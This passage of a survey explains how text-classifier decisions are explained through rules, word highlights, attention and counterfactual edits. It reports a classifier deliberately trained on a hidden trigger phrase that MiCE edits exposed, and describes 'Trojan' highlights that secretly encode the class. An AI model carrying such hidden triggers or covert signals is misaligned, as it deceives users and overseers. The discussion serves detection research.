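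Lopardo and colleagues proved that Anchors never includes a word the classifier ignores if it tries every possible rule. This has not been proved for the approximate search that is normally used. When *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) ran Anchors on decision trees, the rules often included features that were not on the tree's path to the decision. More recent work keeps the same definition of an anchor. For example, *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs.

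### What people could predict from an anchor

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. In two tasks, models used tables of data about people to predict income and rearrest after prison. In the other two, a model answered questions about an image, and the explanation showed which words of the question had led to the answer. Participants predicted the model's output on new inputs before and after seeing explanations, and had to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The table gives the share of their predictions that were correct and, in brackets, the share of inputs for which they made a prediction.

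| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100.0% (43.1%) |
| Rearrest | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| Questions, image 1 | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Questions, image 2 | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

People shown an anchor were nearly always right when they made a prediction. They took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 to 29 seconds for people shown LIME explanations, which give each feature a weight. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

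But the participants with anchors also made far fewer predictions. On the income task, multiplying the two percentages gives roughly 43 correct predictions and no wrong ones per 100 inputs with an anchor, against 61 correct and 28 wrong with LIME. Which is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. On the rearrest task, participants were as accurate with one LIME explanation as with one anchor, and LIME let them make predictions for more than twice as many inputs. With two explanations, accuracy on that task fell to 72.9% with LIME but stayed at 95.8% with anchors. Anchors therefore seem to help people know when they can predict the model. However, none of the tasks was text classification, and the 26 participants were machine learning students, who are not typical readers.

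### Rules with a guarantee

A sufficient reason is a local rule with no exceptions. It is a group of the input's feature values that guarantees the class for every possible input sharing them. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) computes such reasons by starting with all the feature values and trying to drop them one at a time. Each time, a logic solver checks whether any possible input with the remaining values could get a different class. If none could, the dropped value was unnecessary.

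For the review about the dull plot, the method starts with "not", "bad" and "dull" present and "great" absent. The prediction still holds without the conditions on "great" and "dull". Without the condition on "bad" the score can be 0, and without the one on "not" it can be −3, so both must stay. The result is again "not" and "bad", now with a proof. The method needs the classifier's internal calculation in a form that a solver can process, whereas Anchors only needs to run the classifier.

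Ignatiev and colleagues used the same solver to check rules that Anchors found for boosted trees, which are classifiers that add up the scores of many small decision trees. They checked rules for five tables of data about people. A rule failed if any possible input met its conditions but got a different class.

| Dataset | Anchors rules that failed | Average number of conditions, Anchors | Average number of conditions, sufficient reasons |
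|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Rearrest | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures overstate the problem. Anchors aims for 95% precision, so a rule can meet that target and still fail this check because of a single counterexample, even one with a combination of features that no real person has. But some counterexamples are ordinary. Anchors produced the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins" to explain why a small animal classifier labeled a pit viper a reptile. The same data included a toad that met all four conditions, and the model classified it as an amphibian.

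*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested anchors on images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5 by drawing samples from a statistical model of the images. This test tolerates rare exceptions, but the anchors' precision was still well below the requested 0.95, so the strictness of the check does not fully explain why anchors fall short.

Rules are longer when they must guarantee the classifier's prediction. In the German credit data, where the model has 21 features, sufficient reasons, which provide this guarantee, needed nine conditions on average, while anchors needed about two. The short rules were appealing partly because they left out conditions that the classifier required.

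### Rules from neural text classifiers

The exact checks above all concern tables or images. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models* (2018), Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans tried to use rules to describe an entire neural network that classified text. The network sorted posts from online discussion groups into medicine, space, electronics and cryptography.

The method first calculates how a slight increase in each word's weight would change the probability of the class the network predicted. It reduces each result to a sign: 1 if the word occurs and supports the class, −1 if it occurs and counts against it, and 0, in practice, if it is absent. It then selects the 1,000 most informative words and passes their signs to RIPPER-k, an older rule-learning program. RIPPER-k adds conditions to a rule until the rule fits some of the data, then removes the conditions that do not help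 on the rest.

The rules reproduced the network's classes with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.69, for a combined F-score of 0.80. When a rule assigned a class to a post, the network had usually assigned the same one, but the rules missed about three in ten posts. Sushil and colleagues selected this result as the best of many runs with different settings. Scores varied considerably between runs, so a typical run scored lower.

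Some of the rules are intuitive. One classifies a post as being about space if the word "space" supports the class, and it was correct for 116 of 118 posts. Other rules are hard to understand, such as the first rule for electronics, which requires "use" to support the class and "just" to count against it. It was correct for all 24 posts it covered, but there is no obvious connection between electronics and "just". A reader also cannot tell from the post whether the condition holds, because whether a word counts for or against the class is calculated inside the network.

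Another rule assigns a post to electronics if it contains "used" and does not contain "people", "key", "medication" or any of five other words. Sushil and colleagues interpret this as elimination, where the absence of "medication" rules out medicine and the absence of "key" rules out cryptography. This interpretation is sensible, but the conditions are hard to use. A person can see at a glance that a post contains "circuit", but has to read the whole post to check that eight words are missing. Anchors avoids such conditions by using only words that are present, so it cannot express "'great' without 'bad'".

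Other sets of rules scored nearly as well as the chosen one. They shared only 50% to 79% of their exact rules with it, depending on the class, but gave the same result on 94% to 97% of the posts. If quite different rules describe the network's behaviour equally well, finding a particular rule in one set is only weak evidence that the network uses it.

### True rules that are not reasons

The example classifier shows the same problem and is small enough for anyone to check. The decision list shows the defect with "not great", because line 3 classifies "The film is not great" as positive and does not include the word "not". The local rule for the review about the dull plot does not show this defect.

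A local rule for "The film is not great" can use either of two minimal sufficient reasons for the positive class. One is that "great" is present and "bad" is absent. The other is that "great" and "not" are both present, because "not" would cancel the effect of "bad" if "bad" were added. The solver's answer depends on which condition it tries to drop first. Only the second reason reveals the defect, which is that the classifier labels any review containing "not" and "great" as positive, while the first sounds sensible.

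Anchors requires a similar choice. If its altered copies only delete words, "great" alone has a precision of 100%, so the anchor is "great". If the copies can also contain "bad" and "dull", each half the time, the precision of "great" drops to 75% and the anchor becomes "not" and "great". Whether readers see the fault therefore depends on a technical setting that few of them will hear about.

The rule that reveals the fault also misleads readers about why the classifier made this decision. "Not" added nothing to this review's score and appears in the rule only because it would have mattered in other reviews. Yet people will naturally read "if 'not' and 'great', then positive" as meaning that both words pushed the review towards the positive class. A rule states which conditions go together with a class, and readers have to infer the cause themselves. Showing several rules for one decision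 may make them less likely to do so. Anik (2023), in *Using Associative Classifiers as a Surrogate for Explainability in Text Categorization*, presents a method that gives several rules per decision for any text classifier.

Readers can easily mistake a rule about a classifier for a fact about the world. According to one anchor from the rearrest data, the classifier predicts rearrest for unmarried black men with one to five previous offences whose crime was not against property. Ribeiro and colleagues rightly take the rule as a warning that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. Reading it as an explanation of why people are rearrested would be a serious error.

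### What readers say about rules

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) asked 32 people without technical training for their views on various explanation formats. The participants imagined using AI to price a house, estimate their risk of diabetes, choose a self-driving car or revise for an exam on birds. They discussed and ranked cards showing mock explanations, including IF–THEN rules. The cards had placeholder content, so the study shows how people react to the format but not whether it would help them understand a real classifier.

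Several participants felt that rules explained the logic of a decision. One described them as "like human explanation", and others valued the precision of written text, which made it suitable for reports and for discussing a decision. For the bird task, however, some found text insufficient without a picture.

The main complaint was that longer rules quickly lost their simplicity, though short ones could be too vague, as with a description of a bird that "could apply to so many other birds". Jin and colleagues also cite an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which 600 people worked with decision sets of varying complexity. Extra rules and newly introduced features slowed readers down much more than repeated features did. This suggests that the number of conditions is only a rough measure of how hard a rule is to read.

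Designers can only partly control how long a rule is. An input close to the boundary between two classes may need a long rule because almost any change would alter its class. Ribeiro and colleagues show an anchor that uses nine of a person's twelve attributes to explain a prediction of high income made with a probability of only 0.57. Readers learn very little from it except that the decision was close. Some EUCA participants suggested showing only the part of the rules that applied to their own case, with the rest available on request. That would shorten a decision list considerably, but showing one line without the conditions implied by the earlier lines would repeat the mistake about first-class passengers on the Titanic.

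Some participants thought the rules were instructions that people had given to the AI, when they were meant to describe how it decided. This is wrong for rules extracted from a trained network, and a designer would need to say so on the screen. But it is correct for the language model in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, whose instructions contain the rules. That model may still not follow them, since even a clear instruction can have no effect on the answer.

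## Word-level annotations

A word-level annotation marks some of the words in the input with a colour, bold type or a number, and leaves the text unchanged. Like a rule-based explanation, it names words, but it doesn't show how they combine. Suppose a page shows the review "The plot is dull, but the acting is **not bad**". A person may have chosen the two bold words as the best reason to call the review positive. A model may have selected them and then classified the review from them alone. Or a program may have measured, after the decision, how much each word changed the score. The page looks the same in all three cases, but marks made by a person carry no information about any classifier.

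### Words that people marked

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked people to mark the words and phrases in film reviews that would persuade someone to see the film or to avoid it. They called these passages rationales, a term that researchers now also use for words that a model selects. The annotators did not have to mark every such passage and could skim plot summaries. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, with an average of 8.55 passages in each.

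The purpose of the annotations was to train a better classifier. For each marked passage, the program made a copy of the review without it and pushed the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The classifier still needed the rest of the text, since training on the marked passages alone gave worse results than training on reviews with those passages cut out.

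Human rationales record why a person would choose a class, so they vary between annotators. Of four annotators, one marked about 5 passages per review and another about 11. Still, at least 75% of each annotator's passages shared some words with a passage that another annotator had marked. In four cases, one annotator marked a passage as a reason for the positive class and another marked part of it as a reason for the negative class. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Both annotators thought the sentence mattered, but a highlight alone doesn't show which class they thought it supported.

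### Words that a model selects

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a model with two parts. A selector picks words from the input, and a predictor gives its answer from those words alone. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training adjusts both parts together to make this sum as small as possible:

cost = (predictor's error on the selected words) + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

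The error term favours words that are enough for a correct answer. A larger λ₁ gives shorter selections, and a larger λ₂ gives phrases instead of scattered words.

Lei and colleagues tested word selection on beer reviews, using a model that predicted separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For appearance, the model selected 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences that people had labelled as describing appearance. For palate, 80.2% of the selected words came from sentences labelled as describing palate. A model that chose words by their attention weights scored 80.6% for appearance and 65.3% for palate. The test did not examine how the predictor used the selected words.

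This design is attractive because no unmarked word reaches the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show that this guarantee is weaker than it seems. The selector receives the whole input, so it can determine the class itself and signal it to the predictor through its choice of words. For example, it might select "the" from every review it classifies as positive and "is" from every other review. The predictor would learn this code and output the right class. The highlight on "the" would be faithful, in the sense that the predictor received no other word, but it would not explain why the review was classified as positive. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. It is also a case of label leakage.

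The highlights could also encode the class in the position of the marks or in the number of commas among them. To test for this in real models, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to guess the class from the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, without the words. On long film reviews highlighted by a model of Lei and colleagues' type, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Guesses based on the length of the highlighted text and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters were correct 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same measures of the full text. The highlights therefore contain information about the class that no reader would look for, though Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictor uses it.

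A highlight can mislead even if its words look sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector, which chooses the words to highlight, treats "Iran" as a sign of a negative review. But it has also learned from human rationales, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it highlights "disappointed" instead. The predictor then classifies the review as negative, and the reader wrongly attributes this to "disappointed", even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the class.

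As a remedy, they reverse the order. The predictor first classifies the full text, the selector then looks for words that support that decision, and a final check tests whether the predictor gives the same class from those words alone. For the review about the dull plot, "not bad" passes the check with a score of 2, but "not" alone fails because its score of 0 makes the class negative. A highlight that passes is evidence for the decision, but it may leave out words that affected it, such as "dull" here.

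### Four ways to score a word

Most classifiers have no selector, so the marks on their inputs usually come from attribution scores that a program computes after the decision. Four methods of computing these scores are common, and the example review is short enough to try them all by hand.

Deletion is already familiar from the first section:

attribution of word i = s(review) − s(review without word i)

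Deletion gives "not" +5, "bad" +2 and "dull" −1. These add up to 6, although the review's score is 1, because deletion adds the 5 points for the combination of "not" and "bad" to both words' scores.

Shapley values avoid the double counting. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The program starts with none of the words, adds them one by one, and records how much each changes the score. It then averages these changes over every possible order. The three words that matter here have six orders. "Not" adds 5 points in the three orders where "bad" is already present and nothing in the others, so its value is +2.5. "Bad" adds 2 points if "not" is already present and subtracts 3 otherwise, which averages −0.5. "Dull" always subtracts 1 point, so its value is −1. The values now add up to 1, the score of the review. The drawback is the amount of computation.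 Even ten words have more than three million orders, so programs have to estimate the average from a sample.

LIME takes its scores from the coefficients of a linear model that it fits to altered copies of the input. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) describes the procedure for text. LIME makes about 1,000 copies and deletes a random number of randomly chosen words from each. It gives copies closer to the original more weight in the fit.

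The proportion of words the program deletes can change the word scores, even for the same review and classifier. Suppose, as a simplification of LIME, that each word stays in a copy with probability q and that all copies count equally. The best linear fit to the example classifier's score then gives "not" 5q points and "bad" 5q − 3. If words stay half the time, the scores are +2.5 and −0.5, the same as the Shapley values. If they stay 80% of the time, the scores are +4 and +1. When q rises above 0.6, "bad" switches from counting against the review to counting in its favour.

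Gradient methods need access to the inside of a neural network. They calculate how fast the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed very slightly. For the example classifier, let g, b, d and n be 1 if "great", "bad", "dull" and "not" are present and 0 if they are absent, and allow values in between:

s = 2g − 3b − d + 5nb

The slope for "not" is 5b, which is 5 in this review, and the slope for "bad" is 5n − 3, which is 2. Both equal the deletion scores. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, averages the slope along a straight path from an empty input to the real one. On that path n and b rise together from 0 to 1, so the slope for "not" averages 2.5 and the slope for "bad" averages −0.5. These averages equal the Shapley values, though in a large network the methods generally give different scores.

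| Method | "not" | "bad" | "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, plain gradient | +5 | +2 | −1 |
| Shapley values, integrated gradients | +2.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Linear fit, words stay half the time | +2.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Linear fit, words stay 80% of the time | +4 | +1 | −1 |

With positive scores in green and negative ones in red, "bad" is green in two rows and red in the other two. None of the rows is wrong. Deletion measures how this review's score would change without the word, while Shapley values divide the score among the review's words. But no row shows the most important fact, that "not" affects the score only in combination with "bad".

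### Scores and sufficient words

The rules that Anchors, the rule-finding method from the previous section, produces for text are lists of words, so they can also be shown by marking those words in the input. For the review about the dull plot, Anchors marks "not" and "bad". The presence of "bad" is therefore one of the conditions that secure the positive class, although its Shapley value counts against that class.

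Lopardo and Garreau compared LIME with Anchors on classifiers simple enough for the correct explanation to be obvious. One classifier called a review positive if it contained both "not" and "bad", or if it contained "good". For a review with all three words, LIME gave equal positive scores to "not" and "bad" and a higher one to "good". Anchors returned only "good", since that word is enough and no shorter rule exists. Anchors gave the same result for a classifier that looked only for "good", so a reader could not tell the two classifiers apart from these explanations.

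Anchors can also wrongly omit a word because it is repeated too often. A classifier required both "very" and "good", and Anchors correctly named both for "Food is very very very very good!" When the review had a fifth "very", Anchors named only "good". Anchors removes each occurrence of a word separately, with probability one half. With four occurrences, at least one remains in 1 − 0.5⁴ = 93.8% of the copies, which is below the required 95%. With five, at least one remains in 96.9%, so "good" alone qualifies as an explanation. LIME does not have this problem because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

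For a broader test, Lopardo and Garreau used logistic regression, where the model's own coefficients show which words contributed most. They measured the overlap between those words and the ones each method picked, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. LIME scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on three sets of reviews. Anchors scored 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on long film reviews. LIME had an advantage because it fits a linear model and the classifiers were nearly linear. Anchors also looks only for words that are enough for the prediction, whether or not they contribute most. Its low scores show that an anchor is not a reliable list of the most important words.

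### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For most classifiers, nobody knows which words a correct explanation would highlight, so researchers test a highlight by removing words from the input. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, introduced two measures that have become standard. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class for the input x, and let r be the highlighted words.

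comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness measures how much removing the highlighted words lowers the predicted probability. A high score is better because it suggests that the classifier relied on those words. Sufficiency measures how much the probability changes when only those words are kept, so a low score is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness grew out of Zaidan and colleagues' training method, which also compared a review with a copy that lacked the marked passages.

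The review about the dull plot has p = 0.731 for the positive class:

| Highlight | p without it | p from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.231 |
| "bad" | 0.269 | 0.047 | 0.462 | 0.684 |
| "not bad" | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.462 | −0.150 |
| "dull" | 0.881 | 0.269 | −0.150 | 0.462 |

The two measures rank the highlights differently. "Not" scores best on comprehensiveness, because removing it leaves "bad", which sharply lowers the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. Removing "bad" as well restores most of that confidence, so "not bad" scores lower even though it is the more complete highlight. "Not bad" scores best on sufficiency, where its negative value means that the classifier is more confident given those two words alone than given the whole review, which also contains "dull". Most people would choose "not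 bad" as the explanation, but a researcher who reported only comprehensiveness would rank it below "not".

To test attribution scores in the same way, DeYoung and colleagues highlighted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results. They also measured how well the scores ranked the words in human rationales above the rest. These are their figures for film reviews:

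| Source of the scores | Agreement with human rationales | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Excluding the random scores, LIME did best on both measures of faithfulness but agreed least with the human annotations. Attention agreed most with the annotations, but its top words mattered least to the classifier. Someone who chose a method by its agreement with the annotations, which measures plausibility, would therefore have chosen attention.

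Unlike the example classifier, a neural network that has only processed whole sentences may react unpredictably to a few leftover words. This weakens both tests, since the network's predicted probability can fall because the text is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights take no extra computation to obtain and seem to show which words most influenced a prediction, but *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against using them as explanations. It reasons that if the weights explained a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should have led to a different prediction.

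Jain and Wallace compared how attention ranks the words with the rankings from gradients and from deletion. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On long film reviews, the correlation for a network that processes words in sequence was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. For a simpler network, which handles each word separately and averages the results, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. They attribute the difference to the sequential network mixing information from neighbouring words before it applies attention. In the example review, a high weight on "bad" might be a weight on "not bad".

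In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found this part convincing. Jain and Wallace were cautious about what it proves, since gradients and deletion are not ground truth either, and nobody has established how high the correlation should be. On the example classifier, two respectable methods give the word "bad" opposite signs. Still, gradients and deletion generally agreed much better with each other than attention did with either.

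Jain and Wallace tested whether different weights change the prediction by shuffling the weights, or searching for a set as unlike the original as possible, while keeping the rest of the network the same. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" produced the same output, 0.01. Jain and Wallace concluded that presenting "waste" as the reason is misleading, because the two words cannot both be responsible. There were exceptions, such as hospital records that the network had classified as showing diabetes. A few words in these records were decisive, and moving the weights away from them changed the output.

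Wiegreffe and Pinter object to this experiment because the part of the network that calculates the attention weights is trained together with the rest. Changing the weights by hand for one review at a time may therefore produce a combination that no trained network would ever have. They also reject the assumption that a prediction has only one explanation, and argue that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the one attention offers false.

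As a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete second network to imitate the first one's predictions on all reviews while using different attention weights, with some success. On the film reviews, the second network classified as well as the original with clearly different weights, though these were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found one review at a time. On two news tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that giving every word the same weight hardly reduced accuracy. They dropped both tasks because attention contributed nothing there that could explain the predictions.

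Next, they put the weights into a much simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If two sets of weights are equally good explanations, they should be equally useful to this network. On film reviews, the simple network reached an F-score of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The pattern was similar on two other tasks, but on a fourth, about types of anaemia, the imitator's weights worked as well as the original ones.

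This is good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary and tend to pick out words that are useful for the task. That is a weaker claim than saying they explain why a particular review got its class. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their imitator models should worry anyone who treats attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. The remaining dispute is largely about what "explanation" means, and whether a faithful explanation has to rule out other explanations. According to *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the debate is unlikely to be settled soon.

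### A test with known answers

Both sides of that dispute had to use indirect tests, because nobody knew which words the networks had used. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) created cases where this is known. For example, a language model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport. It then receives a passage that places the headquarters in Ankara, followed by a question about where they are. If it answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and the marks should show this. If it answers "Newport", it relied on its memory.

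The test covered five models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Sun and colleagues tried to work out from the five highest scores in the passage whether the model had used the passage or its memory. Deletion scores typically removed about 20% of the uncertainty. Integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9%, although these two methods had scored well on the usual tests of faithfulness. Good results on those tests therefore do not guarantee that the scores show where an answer came from.

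A new method called MechLight did best overall. It identifies the attention head (one of the many attention components in a language model) that most favoured the model's answer over a rival answer, and marks the words to which that head gave weight. It removed about 25% of the uncertainty about which of two passages the model had used. But it requires the rival answer in advance, which is rarely available outside an experiment.

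All the methods became less accurate as the text got longer. With two long passages, deletion and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove these tendencies, so the content did not cause them. If most of the marks are near the end of a long document, they may therefore reflect the method's bias towards later text.

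### How readers misread marks

Even correct scores can mislead readers. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers saw texts with each word's importance marked, and rated how important the words had been to the system. Although the marks directly showed the answer, the ratings also depended on word length, sentence length, the marks on other words in the sentence, and how many such texts the person had already rated. If "not" and "acting" had the same shade in the example review, readers might still judge them differently because "acting" is twice as long.

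The original study used short restaurant reviews and integrated gradients, but *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the same influence of word length with Wikipedia texts and Shapley-based scores, as well as with random scores. Capital letters and a word's grammatical role also made a difference. Schuff and colleagues could compensate for word length and repeated exposure, but they advise designers to test a display on its intended audience before trusting it.

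Readers may also misunderstand the purpose of the marks as a whole. Jacovi and Goldberg list claims that someone might read into a highlight, for example that the marked words support the decision, that they are enough for it, or that they include everything that informed it. If "not bad" is in bold, a reader who expects a summary will wrongly conclude that "dull" made no difference, when it lowered the score by a point. A reader who expects supporting evidence will not draw that conclusion. The bold type does not show which expectation is right.

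### Marking pairs and phrases

One way to show that words interact is to score them together. In the example review, deleting "not" changes the score by 5 and deleting "bad" changes it by 2. If the words acted separately, deleting both would change the score by 7, but it changes by only 2. The difference of 5 comes from the interaction between the two words and is the value in the last row of the scoring table. A line labeled "+5" between the words would be more informative than any of the single-word scores.

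Pairs of words matter most when the input has two parts. In Sun's example, a classifier checks a claim against evidence, and both mention a person called Rodney. Marking the name separately in each text does not show that the classifier connected the two mentions.

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) compared highlights on single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. They used two tasks with two-part inputs, two neural networks and three ways of computing scores, for a total of 12 comparisons. They adjusted the highlights so that each type covered the same number of words.

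| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Single words best in 7 of 12 comparisons, word pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency | Phrase pairs best in 7, single words in 3 |
| Agreement with people's marks | Both kinds of pair better than single words |
| Simulatability | Phrase pairs best in 9 |

Sufficiency here is the share of cases in which the marked words alone produce the same class, so higher is better, unlike in the formula by DeYoung and colleagues. Phrases probably do well on it because they keep together words that belong together, which is also why "not bad" does better than "not". Phrases also include words that contribute nothing to the prediction, which may be why they never ranked first for comprehensiveness.

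The result for simulatability is promising, with a gain of up to 7.9 points in F-score over no explanation, but another neural network made the predictions instead of a person. Each pair in this study also joined a word or phrase from one part of the input to one from the other. A film review has only one part, so these methods would not link "not" to "bad".

### Absent words and missing reasons

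Marks, even in pairs, can only be placed on words that appear in the text. "The film is short" contains none of the example classifier's four words, so its score is 0 and its class is negative. Every method gives every word an attribution of 0, and the resulting text without marks looks like a failed explanation. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, a selector can exploit such a default by using the lack of evidence for all the other classes to indicate the remaining one.

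Gradients could in principle help show the effect of absent words. In the review about the dull plot, the slope for "great" is 2 although the word does not occur, which correctly indicates that adding it would raise the score. But an annotation cannot show this number because it marks only words that occur in the text.

Deletion and Shapley values both give "not" a score of 0 in "The film is not great". If the display prints zeros, a reader who considers that score can notice that the classifier wrongly ignores "not". This is easier to miss in a display that highlights only the important words, because "not" is left unmarked along with "the", "film" and "is".

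Scores also don't explain why a word has its effect. Suppose the film about Iran came with an accurate mark, a red "Iran" with a large negative score. The reader would learn that the word counted against the review. The training data may have included reviews of several bad films set in Iran, or the classifier may have picked up a prejudice from the people who wrote the reviews. The mark would be the same in both cases. A sentence such as "the word 'Iran' lowered the score" would make the direction clearer but wouldn't give the reason.

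## Edited inputs that change the decision

A counterfactual edit is a small change to the input that changes the predicted class. It can explain a decision when word-level annotations have nothing to mark. For example, the classifier labels "The film is short" negative, but no word in the review can be marked as the reason. "The film is short but great" has a score of 2 and is positive, so comparing the two reviews shows that the missing word was "great".

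An edited review doesn't include a reason for the classifier's decision, so readers have to infer one by comparing it with the original. Their conclusion can depend on which edit they see. In "The plot is dull, but the acting is not bad", deleting "not" lowers the score from 1 to −4, and the obvious conclusion is that the classifier handles negation. Deleting "bad" instead lowers the score to −1, which suggests that the classifier treats "bad" as praise. Both edits change the classification to negative, but both conclusions are wrong as general claims. A reader who sees both edits has a better chance of guessing that the classifier scores "not bad" as a single phrase.

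Since "not" and "bad" together guarantee a positive classification, any edit that changes the classification to negative must remove or replace at least one of them.

### Why this class rather than that one

A counterfactual edit answers a contrastive question ("why this rather than that?"). *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example of a question asking where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use. The answer is a drawer. Deleting "not" explains why the answer isn't "on the bed", since a pillow case in use would be on a bed. Changing "clean" to "dirty" explains why it isn't "in the laundry hamper". A highlight could mark both words, but it wouldn't show which alternative each one rules out.

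Cambria and colleagues list three kinds of contrastive question. For a classifier of reviews, these are why it labels a review positive rather than negative, why it labels one review positive and another negative, and why it labeled a review positive last month but labels the same review negative now. An edit explains why a review is labeled positive rather than negative by supplying a very similar review that is labeled negative. It can't explain why retraining the classifier changed a review's label, because the review's text stayed the same.

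### How MiCE finds an edit

MiCE, a method by Ross and colleagues, uses a second model to rewrite the input. This editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. To train it, MiCE removes 20% to 55% of the words from each training text, choosing those with the largest gradients. The editor receives the text with its gaps and a class label in front, and by learning to restore the missing words, it learns which words go with which class.

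To explain a decision, MiCE then works as follows:

1. It removes some of the words with the largest gradients from the input.
2. It puts the other class in front of the text, and the editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways.
3. It runs the classifier on all 15 versions. Depending on whether any of them has the other class, it tries again with fewer or more words removed, up to 55%.
4. If no version works, it keeps the three that came closest and edits those again, for at most three rounds.

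In the review about the dull plot, "not" has the largest gradient, so MiCE would remove it first. The editor, given the target label "negative", might write "the acting is really bad", which scores −4. The reader would see the edit that suggests the classifier handles negation, and might never see the one that removes "bad".

Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three neural classifiers:

| Task | Edits that gave the other class | Average share of words changed |
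|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 17.3% |
| Topics of online discussion posts | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 33.1% |

An editor without the special training still changed the class of 99.5% of the film reviews, but it had to change 36% of the words. Changing the class is fairly easy if the edit can be large, and the training mainly makes the edits smaller. The search is slow, at about 15 seconds per film review.

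The edits are good evidence that the film classifier relied too heavily on ratings written in the reviews. One review praised the acting and the characters and ended with "7/10". When MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", the classifier called the review negative. One edit could not establish a general pattern, but Ross and colleagues also looked at 902 edits that each changed at most 5% of a review. Ratings were among the words that MiCE inserted or removed much more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict.

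In another test, researchers deliberately trained a classifier to favour answers near the phrase "It is interesting to note that". Its accuracy was 84%, the same as a normal classifier's, so measuring accuracy could not expose the flaw. But 17.2% of MiCE's edits contained the phrase.

More recent methods use general-purpose language models as editors. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model edit the text, then runs the classifier on the result. If the class stays the same, the language model gets feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or a written critique, and tries again. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and written critiques as feedback, 90.0% of edits to news articles changed the class, compared with 41.6% for a single request. But the edited articles were less similar to the originals, with a similarity score of 0.527 instead of 0.707. On film reviews, the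 success rate rose from 92.4% to 99.6% with no loss of similarity.

### Three criteria for an edit

Researchers usually judge edits by whether they change the class, how small they are, and how natural the new text is. Ross and colleagues measure these as follows:

flip rate = (edits that give the other class) / (all edits)

minimality = (words inserted, deleted or replaced) / (words in the original)

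fluency = (language model's error on the edited text) / (its error on the original)

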